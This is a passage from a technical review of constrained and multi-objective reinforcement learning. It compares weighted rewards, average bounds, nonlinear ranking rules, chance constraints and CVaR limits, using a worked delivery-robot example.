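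Updating the multiplier added only about 5% to training time for the linear classifier and under 2% for the digit network. Ramirez and colleagues also construct a one-variable problem in which no fixed weight recovers the constrained solution.

### Limits that a person can read

A limit on a discounted total can be as hard to interpret as a weight. Few designers could say whether a robot's expected discounted damage should stay below 3 or 30. Roy and colleagues mention earlier researchers who trained an agent without constraints to see what range of costs was typical before choosing their limits.

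Roy and colleagues' solution is to use only indicator costs, which equal 1 when the agent shows a particular behaviour and 0 otherwise. The expected return of such a cost, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is the share of time the agent spends on the behaviour. The designer can therefore choose a rate, such as 1% of the time on lava, and convert it into a limit by dividing by $1-\gamma$, as in the earlier example of one collision every 50 steps. In practice, they skip the conversion and take a plain average of the indicator over a batch of experience, so that early and late steps count equally.

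Indicators also make it easy to require a behaviour instead of forbidding it. To make the character look at the marker 90% of the time, the designer counts the steps on which it looks away and limits those to 10%. Rewards and penalties are less interchangeable, because an agent that receives a bonus at every step may delay finishing to collect more, while one that receives a penalty at every step may try to end the run early.

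Training was still difficult even with readable limits. The character could meet each of five requirements separately, but when given all five together it settled into trivial behaviour that satisfied them and never reached the goal. Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of runs, and by letting that requirement's multiplier increase the weight on the main reward. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further by building robot tasks entirely from constraints, so the designer does not have to write a reward.

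An indicator ignores severity, so a robot that brushes against a shelf and one that knocks it over both score 1. The designer can define separate indicators for light and heavy contact, each with its own limit, but that brings back some of the complexity that indicators were supposed to remove.

### Relaxing a requirement in the open

Ramirez and colleagues also object to weights for a reason that would apply even if tuning took no effort. A requirement such as "at most 1% of time on lava" is either true or false of the trained agent, so other people can check and dispute it. Anyone who changes 1% to 2% has visibly relaxed the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight can have the same effect, but it looks like routine tuning. In their example, the developers of a classifier that is supposed to treat two groups equally could accept a small gap between the groups in exchange for accuracy, then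 report only the accuracy.

This is a good argument for writing limits down, but a weaker one for training with them. A team can publish a limit, train with whatever weights it likes, and test the result against the limit before release. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that developers who use penalties can still measure the level they reach, but argue that the penalised problem contains no stated level to compare it with. The team can set one separately, but then has to make sure somebody enforces it. Testing is still needed after training under a limit, because a model that meets a requirement on its training data may violate it on new data.

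The argument also applies only to requirements. On preferences, Ramirez and colleagues largely agree with supporters of summing. They recommend penalties or multi-objective methods for soft preferences, regularisers (terms that discourage needlessly complex models), and rough proxies with no clear threshold. A hard limit on such quantities can draw a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable than the problem warrants. They also accept that moderate tuning often gives adequate results. They advise deciding whether a quantity is a preference or a requirement before choosing an algorithm.

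### When less cost stops being useful

An average bound gives the agent no reason to reduce damage below the limit. Supporters of summing consider this a defect, but Ray and colleagues think it usually suits safety. In their view, a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, beyond which further reductions don't make the system meaningfully safer, and the limit belongs at that point. They prefer constrained to multi-objective reinforcement learning because multi-objective reinforcement learning has no standard equivalent of such a limit.

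Some requirements do work like this. Once a model fits in a phone's memory, shrinking it further does nothing more to meet the memory budget. But reducing breakages is usually worthwhile however few there already are. Even Ray and colleagues, when comparing two agents that meet the limit and earn the same reward, prefer the one with the lower average cost over the whole of training.

Saturation calls for a limit on the total only when the accumulated total itself saturates. If a robot is equally safe at any distance beyond two metres from a worker, for example, the designer can instead penalise it only when it comes closer and use an ordinary weighted sum.

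### Reusing what an agent must not do

Ray and colleagues also suggest that constraints transfer between tasks better than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product may be of little use for another, but a cost for striking a person is relevant whatever the robot is building. They conjecture that this will help when an agent learns its signals from human data, because the division into "do"s and "don't"s narrows the search. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which studies how to infer rewards from expert demonstrations, similarly calls the treatment of safety essential for learned rewards to transfer efficiently to new tasks.

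However, a constraint inferred from safe demonstrations may carry over to a new task but not to a new vehicle. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) examines methods that infer such constraints. These methods tend to recover the states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the failures themselves, and those states depend on the machine that supplied the data. A heavy truck has to start braking further from a wall than a light cart does, so a constraint learned from the truck would be too cautious for the cart, and one learned from the cart would be dangerous for the truck.

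In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine whether designers need to learn constraints separately or could include them in a learned reward. They find that including them in the reward makes the learning problem simpler, but the results generalise less well.

Even if the conjecture is right, the cost function is the part that transfers, and a designer could also reuse it in a weighted sum. The advantage of a limit is that it means the same thing when the new task has larger or smaller rewards, whereas the same weight may then produce quite different behaviour. A weight instead keeps the exchange rate between damage and parcels fixed, and supporters of weighted sums value that kind of stability. The choice depends on whether the designer is more certain about which outcome is acceptable or about the exchange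 rate.

### Where limits come from

Somebody still has to choose the limit. Ray and colleagues call it a "human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that people choose before training. In their experiments they set it at 25 unsafe steps per run of 1,000. Later experiments in Achiam's thesis used 25 for a simple robot moving between goals, 50 for a wheeled robot pressing buttons and 200 for a four-legged robot pressing buttons. These limits look fitted to the difficulty of each environment, since having legs doesn't justify allowing a robot more accidents. Achiam says the benchmark tests learning methods and can't show whether a system is safe to deploy.

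Achiam describes how nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers set safety requirements. They start with the harms they want to prevent, called losses, and identify the hazards likely to cause them. They assess each risk by how severe and frequent the incidents would be. They then write requirements that must be met for the risk to count as controlled, divide these among the parts of the system, and verify them at reviews throughout the system's life. Because accidents can arise from interactions between parts, they treat safety as a property of the whole system. Achiam thinks most AI safety researchers don't know these methods.

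Engineers who follow this process still weigh harms against benefits to decide how much risk is acceptable, but they do so in advance, using evidence about accidents. A designer who receives the resulting limit doesn't have to reconstruct that judgement as a penalty weight. Limits can also come from a device's memory, a customer's contract or a regulator. OpenAI suggested in 2019 that governments might one day use measures of safety like these to set standards.

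Even when each limit has a source, the limits can conflict. *Multi-Constraint Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) gives the example of a car that must avoid collisions and keep its distance from stationary objects. On some roads it can't do both and still move forward. The list of constraints may also be incomplete. Mike Cook, an AI researcher quoted in VentureBeat's *The limitations of AI safety tools*, objected that OpenAI's approach needs "a lot of rules". Ray and colleagues acknowledge a related objection, that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want, because designers can get costs wrong too.

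Training can at least reveal some badly chosen limits. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no model can satisfy the constraint. If the multiplier settles, its value shows how much task reward could be gained per unit by loosening the limit. With a limit of 0.5, the delivery robot could earn 0.6 more task reward for every extra 0.1 of damage allowed, or 6 per unit of damage. A designer who considers a unit of damage only as bad as losing 3 units of task reward, like the one who compared the medium route with a gamble, would learn from this that the limit is too strict.

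## The case for keeping rewards separate and ranking by a nonlinear rule

A weighted sum and an average bound are two of many ways to rank policies by several expected returns. Supporters of multi-objective reinforcement learning think the agent should receive every signal separately, as a vector, and the designer should then choose the ranking rule that fits the task.

### Reasons to keep the signals apart

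A single reward is just a vector with one entry. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that turning a vector into one number loses information. An agent that receives a reward of 7 can't tell whether it earned 7 or earned 10 and lost 3 to a penalty. It can therefore learn only how to act under the weights that somebody chose before training.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley give the example of a self-driving vehicle whose designers balanced travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use in one reward. If the price of fuel rises sharply, the designers have to change the reward and retrain the vehicle. A multi-objective agent can work out good policies for many trade-offs in advance, then switch between them immediately. Vamplew and colleagues consider this ability vital for advanced AI because people's preferences can change quickly, as they have on climate change and public health.

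This is a good argument for separate signals, but it doesn't favour a nonlinear rule. The vehicle in the example adapts by giving fuel more weight, so it still uses a weighted sum. A supporter of summing could let an agent learn each signal's return separately and add the returns at the end.

The safety argument has a similar gap. Silver and colleagues imagined an agent that earns a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects and, to collect more, learns to use tools, persuade people to help and even build a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system enslaves humanity to make paperclips. They want safety and ethics to be objectives in their own right. A weighted sum can include those objectives too, but it lets enough pebbles make up for any amount of harm, which some nonlinear rules don't allow.

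Vamplew and colleagues also describe two advantages after deployment. Suppose a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system that tracks each objective separately could detect that the trade-off is unfamiliar, then ask a human or shut down. After an accident, a single-reward agent can report little more than that its action maximised its reward, while a multi-objective agent can report which objectives it traded off and what a different trade-off would have led to. Both advantages are plausible, but they too come from predicting each objective separately and don't depend on the rule used to combine the predictions.

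### Ranking the three routes

The case for nonlinear rules has to rest on the rankings themselves. Skalse and Abate define several, each based on the expected returns of a policy. For the delivery robot, the main ones are:

- Strict priority (lexicographic order): less damage always wins, and task reward matters only if the damage is exactly equal.
- Priority with a threshold: the same, except that all damage up to the threshold counts as equal.
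- Worst objective: a policy's score is its lowest return on any objective.
- Constraint satisfaction: a policy within the limit beats one outside it. Within the limit, more task reward wins. Outside it, less damage wins.
- Thresholds met: a policy's score is the number of thresholds it reaches.

The usual constrained problem does not include the last part of constraint satisfaction. Priority with a threshold gives the same ranking as constraint satisfaction, except when two policies both exceed the limit and do equal damage. In that case, priority with a threshold ranks them by task reward, while constraint satisfaction treats them as equal.

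| Rule | Setting | Ranking of the routes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Weight of 3 on damage | Fast, medium, slow |
| Strict priority | Damage first | Slow, medium, fast |
| Priority with a threshold | Threshold of 0.5 on damage | Medium, slow, fast |
| Worst objective | Task reward and a safety score of 10 × (1 − damage) | Medium, slow, fast |
| Constraint satisfaction | Limit of 0.5 on damage | Medium, slow, fast |
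| Thresholds met | Task reward of at least 5, damage of at most 0.5 | Medium, then fast and slow tied |

The worst-objective rule needs a common scale because it compares task reward directly with safety. On the scale in the table, the fast, medium and slow routes have lowest scores of 0, 5 and 4, so the medium route wins. If the safety score were 5 × (1 − damage) instead, the medium route's lowest score would fall to 2.5 and the slow route would win. The designer therefore still has to choose an exchange rate between task reward and safety.

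Strict priority needs no exchange rate, but it is extreme: a new route that earned 9 and did 0.001 units of damage would rank below the slow route. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only objectives that nobody would trade off, and that such objectives may be uncommon. They mention an earlier algorithm that gives each objective some slack, which serves much the same purpose as a threshold.

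Strict priority keeps some convenient properties of a single reward. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, in a finite discounted MDP, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal under strict priority from every starting state. Under an average bound, the best policy may have to randomise, and the best stationary policy may depend on the starting state. They trace the difference to the axioms, since strict priority violates only continuity, while an average bound also violates independence.

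### Averaging before or after applying the rule

So far each rule has applied to expected returns. A designer could instead apply it to the return of each run and average the results. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) calls the first version outer and the second inner, and the two can rank policies differently.

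Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose between the fast and slow routes, and each delivery counts as a run. With the original safety score, it averages 7 on the task and 5 on safety, so applying the worst-objective rule to the averages gives 5. Applying the rule to each delivery instead gives 0 for the fast route and 4 for the slow one, which average to 2.

| Policy | Worst of the averages | Average of the worst scores |
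|---|---|---|
| Always medium | 5 | 5 |
| Fast on half of deliveries, slow on the rest | 5 | 2 |
| Fast on 3 deliveries in 8, slow on the rest | 6.25 | 2.5 |

The outer version favours the last policy because its good safety record on slow deliveries offsets its bad record on fast ones. The inner version favours the medium route because a good delivery cannot make up for a bad one.

An inner rule scores each run and ranks policies by their average score, so it is a case of expected utility and satisfies the independence axiom. A supporter of the reward hypothesis can therefore accept it as a coherent goal, although it may not break down into a reward for each step. Skalse and Abate prove that this breakdown can be impossible for risk-averse goals. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two step-by-step rewards rank all conceivable runs the same way, the return of one equals the return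 of the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. So no step-by-step reward can have a return equal to, for example, the logarithm of another reward's return.

The outer worst-objective rule violates independence, just as a bound on an average does. Under this rule, the slow route scores 4 and the fast route scores 0, but a coin flip between them scores higher than the slow route.

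The two versions also differ in how much memory the agent needs. Skalse and Abate suggest that the worst-objective rule may require a non-stationary policy, because the best next action can depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. This is true of the inner version, and of agents that can't randomise. For the outer version, a stationary randomised policy is always enough, because it can match the expected returns of any policy with memory.

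### Which rules a single reward can reproduce

Skalse and Abate's counterpart to Harsanyi's theorem concerns outer rules: if a single reward that depends only on the current state and action ranks every policy as the rule does, so does some weighted sum of the signals. The proof works with occupancy measures:

1. Write each signal as a list of numbers $r_i$, one for each pair of state and action. Up to a constant factor, its expected return is $r_i \cdot \omega$. The single reward $r$ likewise has the return $r \cdot \omega$.
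2. The rule depends only on the returns of the original signals. If two policies have the same return on every signal, the rule ranks them equally, so they must also have the same return under $r$. Writing $\delta$ for the difference between their occupancy measures, $r \cdot \delta = 0$ whenever $r_i \cdot \delta = 0$ for every $i$.
3. The achievable occupancy measures form a solid polytope within a flat space. Any direction in that space, once scaled down far enough, is the difference between two points of the polytope. Scaling doesn't change whether a product is zero, so step 2 holds for every direction.
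4. By a standard fact of linear algebra, a linear function that is zero wherever $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are all zero is a weighted sum of them. The return of $r$ is therefore $\sum_i w_i V_i(\pi)$ plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.

No single reward of this kind can therefore reproduce a rule that ranks policies differently from every weighted sum. Strict priority is one such rule. The medium route and the coin flip between fast and slow both do 0.5 units of damage, but the coin flip earns more, so a single reward that matches strict priority must score it higher by some fixed amount. Suppose the robot then replaces a tiny fraction of its medium deliveries with slow ones. The new policy does slightly less damage than the coin flip, so strict priority ranks it higher. But its score under the single reward changes too little to close the gap, so the coin flip still scores higher.

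For constraint satisfaction, the reversal between the slow route, the fast route and the coin flip already rules out a single reward. Skalse and Abate's corollary makes this general, with three exceptions:

- The task reward and the constrained signal rank all policies the same way. Either one can then serve as the single reward.
- No policy meets the limit. The rule then ranks policies by the constrained signal alone.
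- Every policy meets the limit. The rule then ranks policies by task reward alone.

In all three cases a single reward is enough. The formal statement of the second exception also covers a limit that the safest policies only just meet, such as zero damage for the delivery robot, but only if all those policies earn the same task reward. They prove similar corollaries for other rules. For example, a single reward can reproduce the worst-objective ranking only if one objective is the worst for every policy.

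### Tasks that are not full rankings

A designer may not have a full ranking in mind. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which the reward should make better than all the others;
- a partial ranking of policies, which can leave some pairs uncompared;
- a partial ranking of trajectories, meaning the sequences of states and actions that a run can produce. An example is to reach the goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, a subgoal within 20.

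"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (Abel et al., 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering over policies, and a partial ordering over trajectories. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the latest step, can express. Its algorithms find a suitable reward in polynomial time if one exists, and otherwise report that there is none.

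In one counterexample, the agent chooses between two actions in each of two states, and the designer accepts only the policies that use different actions in the two states. Any reward that makes both of these policies optimal makes both actions optimal in each state, so the two unacceptable policies, which use the same action in both states, are also optimal.

A lower and an upper limit together can express this task. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, counts how often the agent takes the second action, with a discount factor of 0.9 so that later uses count for less. The count is 0 if the agent never takes it and 10 if it always does. Requiring a count between 2 and 8 excludes those two policies and keeps the acceptable ones. A single threshold cannot do this, because the acceptable policies have counts between those of the two excluded policies.

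Miura also proves that limits can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones if and only if no unacceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of acceptable ones. If all the policies are deterministic, this holds whenever no acceptable policy shares an occupancy measure with an unacceptable one. However, the method may need a separate reward for each unacceptable policy, and it uses limits only to sort policies, with no task reward to maximise within them.

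Bowling and colleagues reply that these counterexamples depend on which information the reward function receives. If the agent also remembered its action in the other state, a reward for choosing a different action would express the task above. They reject another counterexample outright because it requires a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies produce identical outcomes, so a designer who cares about outcomes has no reason to prefer either.

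### Objectives with different discount factors

Vamplew and colleagues argue that objectives on different time scales can't share a reward signal. An animal has to respond to pain immediately but can put off eating for hours or days. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) makes this argument precise and proposes a solution.

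In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so future play counts for little. A day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

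The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, the worst of the four plans.

The general result follows from a short calculation. Take two plans that begin with the same action, and let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between their values for objective $i$ as judged tomorrow. Judged today, that difference is $\gamma_i \Delta_i$. If the combined objective has fixed weights and a discount factor $\gamma$ of its own, then today's and tomorrow's judgements agree only if

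$$w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1 + w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2 = \gamma\,(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2)$$

If two plans differ only on the first objective, $\Delta_2 = 0$ and so $\gamma_1 = \gamma$, and the same reasoning for the second objective gives $\gamma_2 = \gamma$. The equation therefore holds for all plans only if both objectives have the same discount factor. Pitis concludes that when the discount factors differ, no Markov combination of the objectives satisfies the expected-utility axioms, stays consistent over time and ranks two plans equally whenever they are equal on every objective.

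The solution is to multiply each weight by its objective's discount factor after every step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 on play and 0.9 on work. Playing again would score $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 2.7 = 2.68$, while working would score $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$, so the agent works. It has to store only one extra number per objective. The drawback is that the first day's preferences govern all later days, so Pitis also suggests letting their influence fade.

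This result supports keeping the signals separate but not combining them nonlinearly, because the agent still maximises a weighted sum at every moment. Pitis considers fixed weights justified when all objectives share a discount factor.

### Where the rules sit among 17 formalisms

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective, which they call formalisms. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they prove whether the first can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the second can, in every finite environment. The multi-objective formalisms fall on three levels above the ordinary Markov reward:

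| Formalism | How it ranks policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | By the expected total of one step-by-step reward | Weighted sum |
| Inner multi-objective | By the average of a score for each run | Worst objective in each run |
| Outer multi-objective | By a score computed from the expected returns | Worst expected return |
| Generalised outer multi-objective | By any complete ranking of lists of expected returns | Strict priority |

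Each row can express everything in the rows above it, and more. The last row still isn't the most expressive, because it can't distinguish policies that differ only in what they do in states the agent never reaches.

Constrained problems aren't listed as a separate formalism, but these definitions show where they belong. They violate independence, so they can't be in the first two rows, which both satisfy it. Constraint satisfaction fits in the third row because a single score can represent it. Each feasible policy's score is its task return, and each infeasible policy's score is the negative of its damage, minus a constant large enough to put it below every feasible policy. Priority with a threshold belongs in the fourth row because it applies strict priority to policies above the threshold, which no single score can represent.

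The hierarchy depends on some generous assumptions. To express every inner rule, an outer rule may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. For a grid of 100 squares with four moves, that is 40,000 rewards. An outer rule that uses only average task reward and average damage can't distinguish steady small damage from occasional large damage. Subramani and colleagues also consider only policies without memory, and note that parts of the ordering fail once policies can depend on the past.

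They don't measure how hard each formalism is to optimise, but they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general. For smooth outer rules, Skalse and Abate sketch a practical method. If $U$ is the score computed from the expected returns, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla U = \sum_i \frac{\partial U}{\partial V_i}\,\nabla V_i$$

At each update, the agent improves a weighted sum of the rewards, using the nonlinear rule's partial derivatives as weights, and then recalculates those weights for its new policy. Lagrangian methods adjust the weight on a cost in a similar way. The derivative-based method doesn't apply directly to constraint satisfaction, because the score jumps at the limit.

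### How much the theorems demand

Skalse and Abate's theorem requires a single reward to rank every policy correctly, using only the states the agent already observes, which is much more demanding than requiring the same best policy. They require the full ranking because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy. Abel and colleagues add that naming the best policy leaves out much of what a designer means by a task. In a small grid with a goal and a fire, it doesn't specify whether standing still is better than walking into the fire. Subramani and colleagues choose full rankings because they contain the most information and so reveal the most differences between formalisms.

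These are good reasons to want a reward that ranks imperfect policies sensibly, but they don't justify requiring it to order every pair correctly. Under the theorem, a reward that misorders one pair of policies counts as a failure just as much as one that misorders half of them. Yet many errors in ranking dissimilar policies may never matter, because training algorithms mostly compare a policy with slight variations of itself. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer would lose by approximating a nonlinear rule with a single reward. Knowing the size of that loss would be more informative than knowing only that the rankings differ.

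No single reward can reproduce strict priority's ranking of the delivery robot's policies, but a single reward with any weight above 6 on damage leads to the same best policy, which is to always take the slow route. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. In an unknown environment, the designer can't be sure that a given weight is high enough, whereas strict priority needs no weight.

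The restriction to existing states matters for some rules but not for average bounds. Extra memory solves Pitis's problem and Abel and colleagues' two-action task. It also lets a single reward express an inner rule, because the agent can track its totals during the run. It doesn't let a single reward express an average bound, because the reversal between the slow route, the fast route and the coin flip arises in a single decision, where there is nothing to remember. For average bounds, how much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on whether the designer needs the whole ranking or only the best policy.

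## The case for bounding something other than the average

A bound on the average permits rare disasters. If average damage is limited to 0.5 units per run, a robot may do no damage in 99 runs out of 100 and 50 units in the other. Critics of average bounds still want limits, but on something else, such as the chance of an accident or the damage in each run. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of landing an aircraft, where a 99% chance of success may not be good enough.

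The choice changes what the delivery robot does. Treat each delivery as a run and compare four requirements:

| Requirement on damage | Best policy | Task reward | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5 on average | Fast on half of deliveries, slow on the rest | 7 | 0.5 |
| At most a 10% chance of more than 0.5 | Fast on 10%, medium on 90% | 6.4 | 0.55 |
| At most 0.5 on average over the worst tenth of runs | Always medium | 6 | 0.5 |
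| At most 0.5 in every run | Always medium | 6 | 0.5 |

Under the average bound, half of the deliveries do a full unit of damage. The 10% cap reduces that to 10% of deliveries, and the best policy under either of the last two requirements never takes the fast route. The best policy under the cap does 0.55 units of damage on average, which would break the average limit, so the cap is not simply a stricter average bound. A designer who imposes both the cap and the average bound gets a robot that takes the fast route on 10% of deliveries, the medium route on 80% and the slow route on 10%, and earns 6.2.

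### Which constraints can replace which

Wachi and colleagues compare constraints by the policies they allow. One form of constraint can be transformed into another if, for every constraint of the first form, some constraint of the second form allows exactly the same policies. A conservative approximation allows only policies that the original constraint allows, but it may exclude some of them. A constraint that no policy can meet is therefore a conservative approximation of every other constraint, so the usefulness of an approximation depends on how many good policies it excludes.

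A designer can try to turn a new requirement into an average bound by redefining the cost or by augmenting the state. State augmentation adds information to what the agent observes, so that the cost of a step can depend on what happened earlier in the run. In the table, $C = \sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)$ is the total cost of one run, so an ordinary average bound is $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$.

| Form | Requirement | Can an average bound replace it? |
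|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint on total cost | $P(C > d) \le \delta$ | Yes, if the agent tracks its running total |
| Chance constraint on unsafe states | $P(\text{any unsafe visit}) \le \delta$ | Yes, if the agent remembers whether it has made one |
| Conditional value at risk | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$ | No, but some average bounds imply it |
| Variance | $\mathrm{Var}(C) \le v$ | No, but some average bounds imply it |
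| Convex constraint | $g(V_{c_1}, \dots, V_{c_m}) \le 0$ with $g$ convex | Not by one, but a set of them can match or imply it |
| Per-step limit | $P(c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi_t) = 1$ for every $t$ | Yes, with a new cost and a limit of zero |
| Almost-sure budget | $P(C \le d) = 1$ | Yes, with the running total and a limit of zero |
| Temporal-logic rule | $P(\text{run satisfies } \varphi) \ge 1-\delta$ | Yes, if a run breaks the rule at a definite moment and the agent tracks its progress |
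| Ability to return | From every state reached, some policy returns to the start with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ | Only if the designer knows how the environment works |

### Chance constraints

Suppose the designer wants to cap the chance that the robot ever enters an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues relate this to an average bound in two steps:

$$P(\text{any unsafe visit}) \;\le\; \sum_t P(s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe visits}]$$

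The first step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The second holds because each unsafe step adds 1 to the count. So if the expected number of unsafe steps, without discounting, is at most $\delta$, the chance of any unsafe step is at most $\delta$. The average bound is therefore a conservative approximation of the chance constraint.

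Limiting the average number of unsafe steps can be a very strict approximation to limiting the chance of a visit. Suppose a robot enters an unsafe area on one run in 20 and then spends 20 steps there. The chance of a visit is 5%, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 1. If a designer wanted to cap the chance at 5% and set the average limit at 0.05, the robot could enter on at most one run in 400.

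Letting the agent observe one extra bit, which records whether it has already been in an unsafe state, removes the gap. The designer can then assign a cost of 1 to the first visit and 0 to later ones, so the expected total cost equals the probability of ever visiting an unsafe state. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) uses the same idea for chance constraints on total cost. The state includes the running total, and the agent incurs a separate cost of 1 at the end of the run if that total exceeds the budget.

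A chance constraint is therefore still a bound on an average, but of a different quantity. People who prefer it to a limit on average damage object to averaging damage, not to averaging in general. Nor does a chance constraint settle their dispute with supporters of summing, who could instead subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each run that does more than 0.5 units of damage.

Counting bad runs, however, does not account for how bad they are. If the fast route did 100 units of damage instead of 1, the 10% cap would still allow it on a tenth of deliveries. And once a run has broken the limit, the constraint gives the agent no reason to prevent further damage on that run.

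### The worst runs and the spread of outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account by averaging the cost over the worst runs. Sootla and colleagues give the standard formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\nu \left( \nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\ C - \nu)\bigr] \right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, the CVaR is the average cost over the worst tenth of runs. The best choice of $\nu$ is a cost level that separates those runs from the others, and the second term adds their average excess over it. For the robot that uses the fast route on 10% of deliveries and the medium route on the rest, $\nu = 0.5$ gives $0.5 + 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is the damage done on the fast route. If that route did 100 units of damage, the CVaR would be 100.

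Redefining the cost cannot turn a CVaR limit into a single average bound. If two policies satisfy an average bound, so does tossing a coin to choose between them, because the average cost of the mixture lies between theirs. A CVaR limit can exclude the mixture even when both policies satisfy it. Always taking the medium route has a CVaR of 0.5. So does taking the fast route on 5% of deliveries and the slow route on the rest, since the worst tenth is half fast and half slow. Tossing a fair coin between these two policies gives 2.5% fast and 50% medium, which raises the average of the worst tenth to 0.625.

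If the designer fixes $\nu$, however, the expression inside the brackets is an ordinary expected value. An agent that tracks its running total can then train under a bound on that value. A policy meets the CVaR limit exactly when it satisfies this bound for at least one value of $\nu$. Sootla and colleagues describe earlier work that adjusts $\nu$ during training, alongside the policy and a multiplier.

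Variance works similarly, because it is also a minimum of expected values:

$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = \min_m\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(C - m)^2\bigr]$$

For any fixed $m$, a bound on the average squared distance from $m$ also bounds the variance. Wachi and colleagues describe a limit on the variance of the task return and consider it particularly useful in finance, where investors compare expected profit with its standard deviation. A variance limit is a poor safety requirement by itself. A robot that always takes the fast route has no variance in its damage, while one that tosses a coin between the fast and slow routes has a variance of 0.25. A variance limit below 0.25 would allow only the first robot, even though it does more damage on average.

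### Convex constraints on averages

*Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, by Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, constrains a convex function of several expected totals. For example, a building's owner might tolerate a noisy robot or a clumsy one, but not a robot that is both. If $x$ is expected damage and $y$ is expected noise, the owner could require $x^2 + y^2 \le 1$.

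This region is a disc, but a bound on the average of a weighted sum of damage and noise cuts the plane along a straight line. Matching the disc exactly takes infinitely many such bounds, one for each tangent. A finite set of bounds can approximate the disc conservatively with a polygon inside it. If the allowed region is itself a polygon, finitely many bounds match it exactly.

Brantley and colleagues show that the problem stays convex in the occupancy measure, so it remains practical to solve in a small environment. The same is true when the objective is a concave function of expected reward, although training then needs a reward that changes with the policy. But such a convex constraint doesn't prevent rare disasters, because it still depends only on expected totals.

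### Limits on every step

A per-step limit applies to the cost of each action rather than to an average. The threshold can vary, as a speed limit does along a road. Gattami (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints*, points out that such a limit amounts to a list of allowed actions in each state. If the designer knows the costs, they can restrict the agent to that list and otherwise train it as usual. If the costs are unknown, the agent has to learn them by trying actions, so some violations during learning are inevitable. Gattami's method turns the problem into a game against an opponent with finitely many moves. This keeps the reward within fixed bounds, whereas a multiplier can grow indefinitely.

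To write a per-step limit as an average bound, the designer can count violations and set the limit on the average count to zero. The count can't be negative, so its average is zero only if violations have no chance of happening. This works for any rule that must hold in every run, but it leaves no slack. Many guarantees for constrained training assume that some policy does strictly better than the limit requires, and no policy can have fewer than zero violations.

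A milder version limits the expected cost at each step, $\mathbb{E}[c(s_t, a_t)] \le \xi_t$. With fixed thresholds, this is a separate average bound for each time step. Wachi and colleagues also argue the converse, that an ordinary average bound can be transformed into limits of this kind. Their proof sets each threshold to the expected budget remaining at that step, which depends on the policy, so a designer can't set the thresholds in advance. Suppose a run has two steps and a total cost limit of 1. One policy incurs a cost of 0.9 and then 0.1, and another incurs 0.1 and then 0.9. Fixed thresholds that allow both policies must be at least 0.9 at each step, so they also allow a policy with a total cost of 1.8.

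### A budget for every run

An almost-sure budget limits the total cost of a run and has to hold with probability 1. Sootla and colleagues reduce this problem to ordinary reinforcement learning by showing the agent how much of its budget is left:

1. At the start of the run, the remaining budget is the whole allowance: $z_0 = d$.
2. After each step, subtract the cost and rescale: $z_{t+1} = \bigl(z_t - c(s_t, a_t)\bigr)/\gamma$. The division is there because the next step's costs count only $\gamma$ times as much, so the same allowance covers more of them.
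3. Add $z_t$ to what the agent observes.
4. Give the agent its usual reward while $z_t \ge 0$. Once $z_t$ is negative, replace the reward with a large fixed penalty at every step.
5. Train any standard algorithm on the result, with no constraint and no multiplier.

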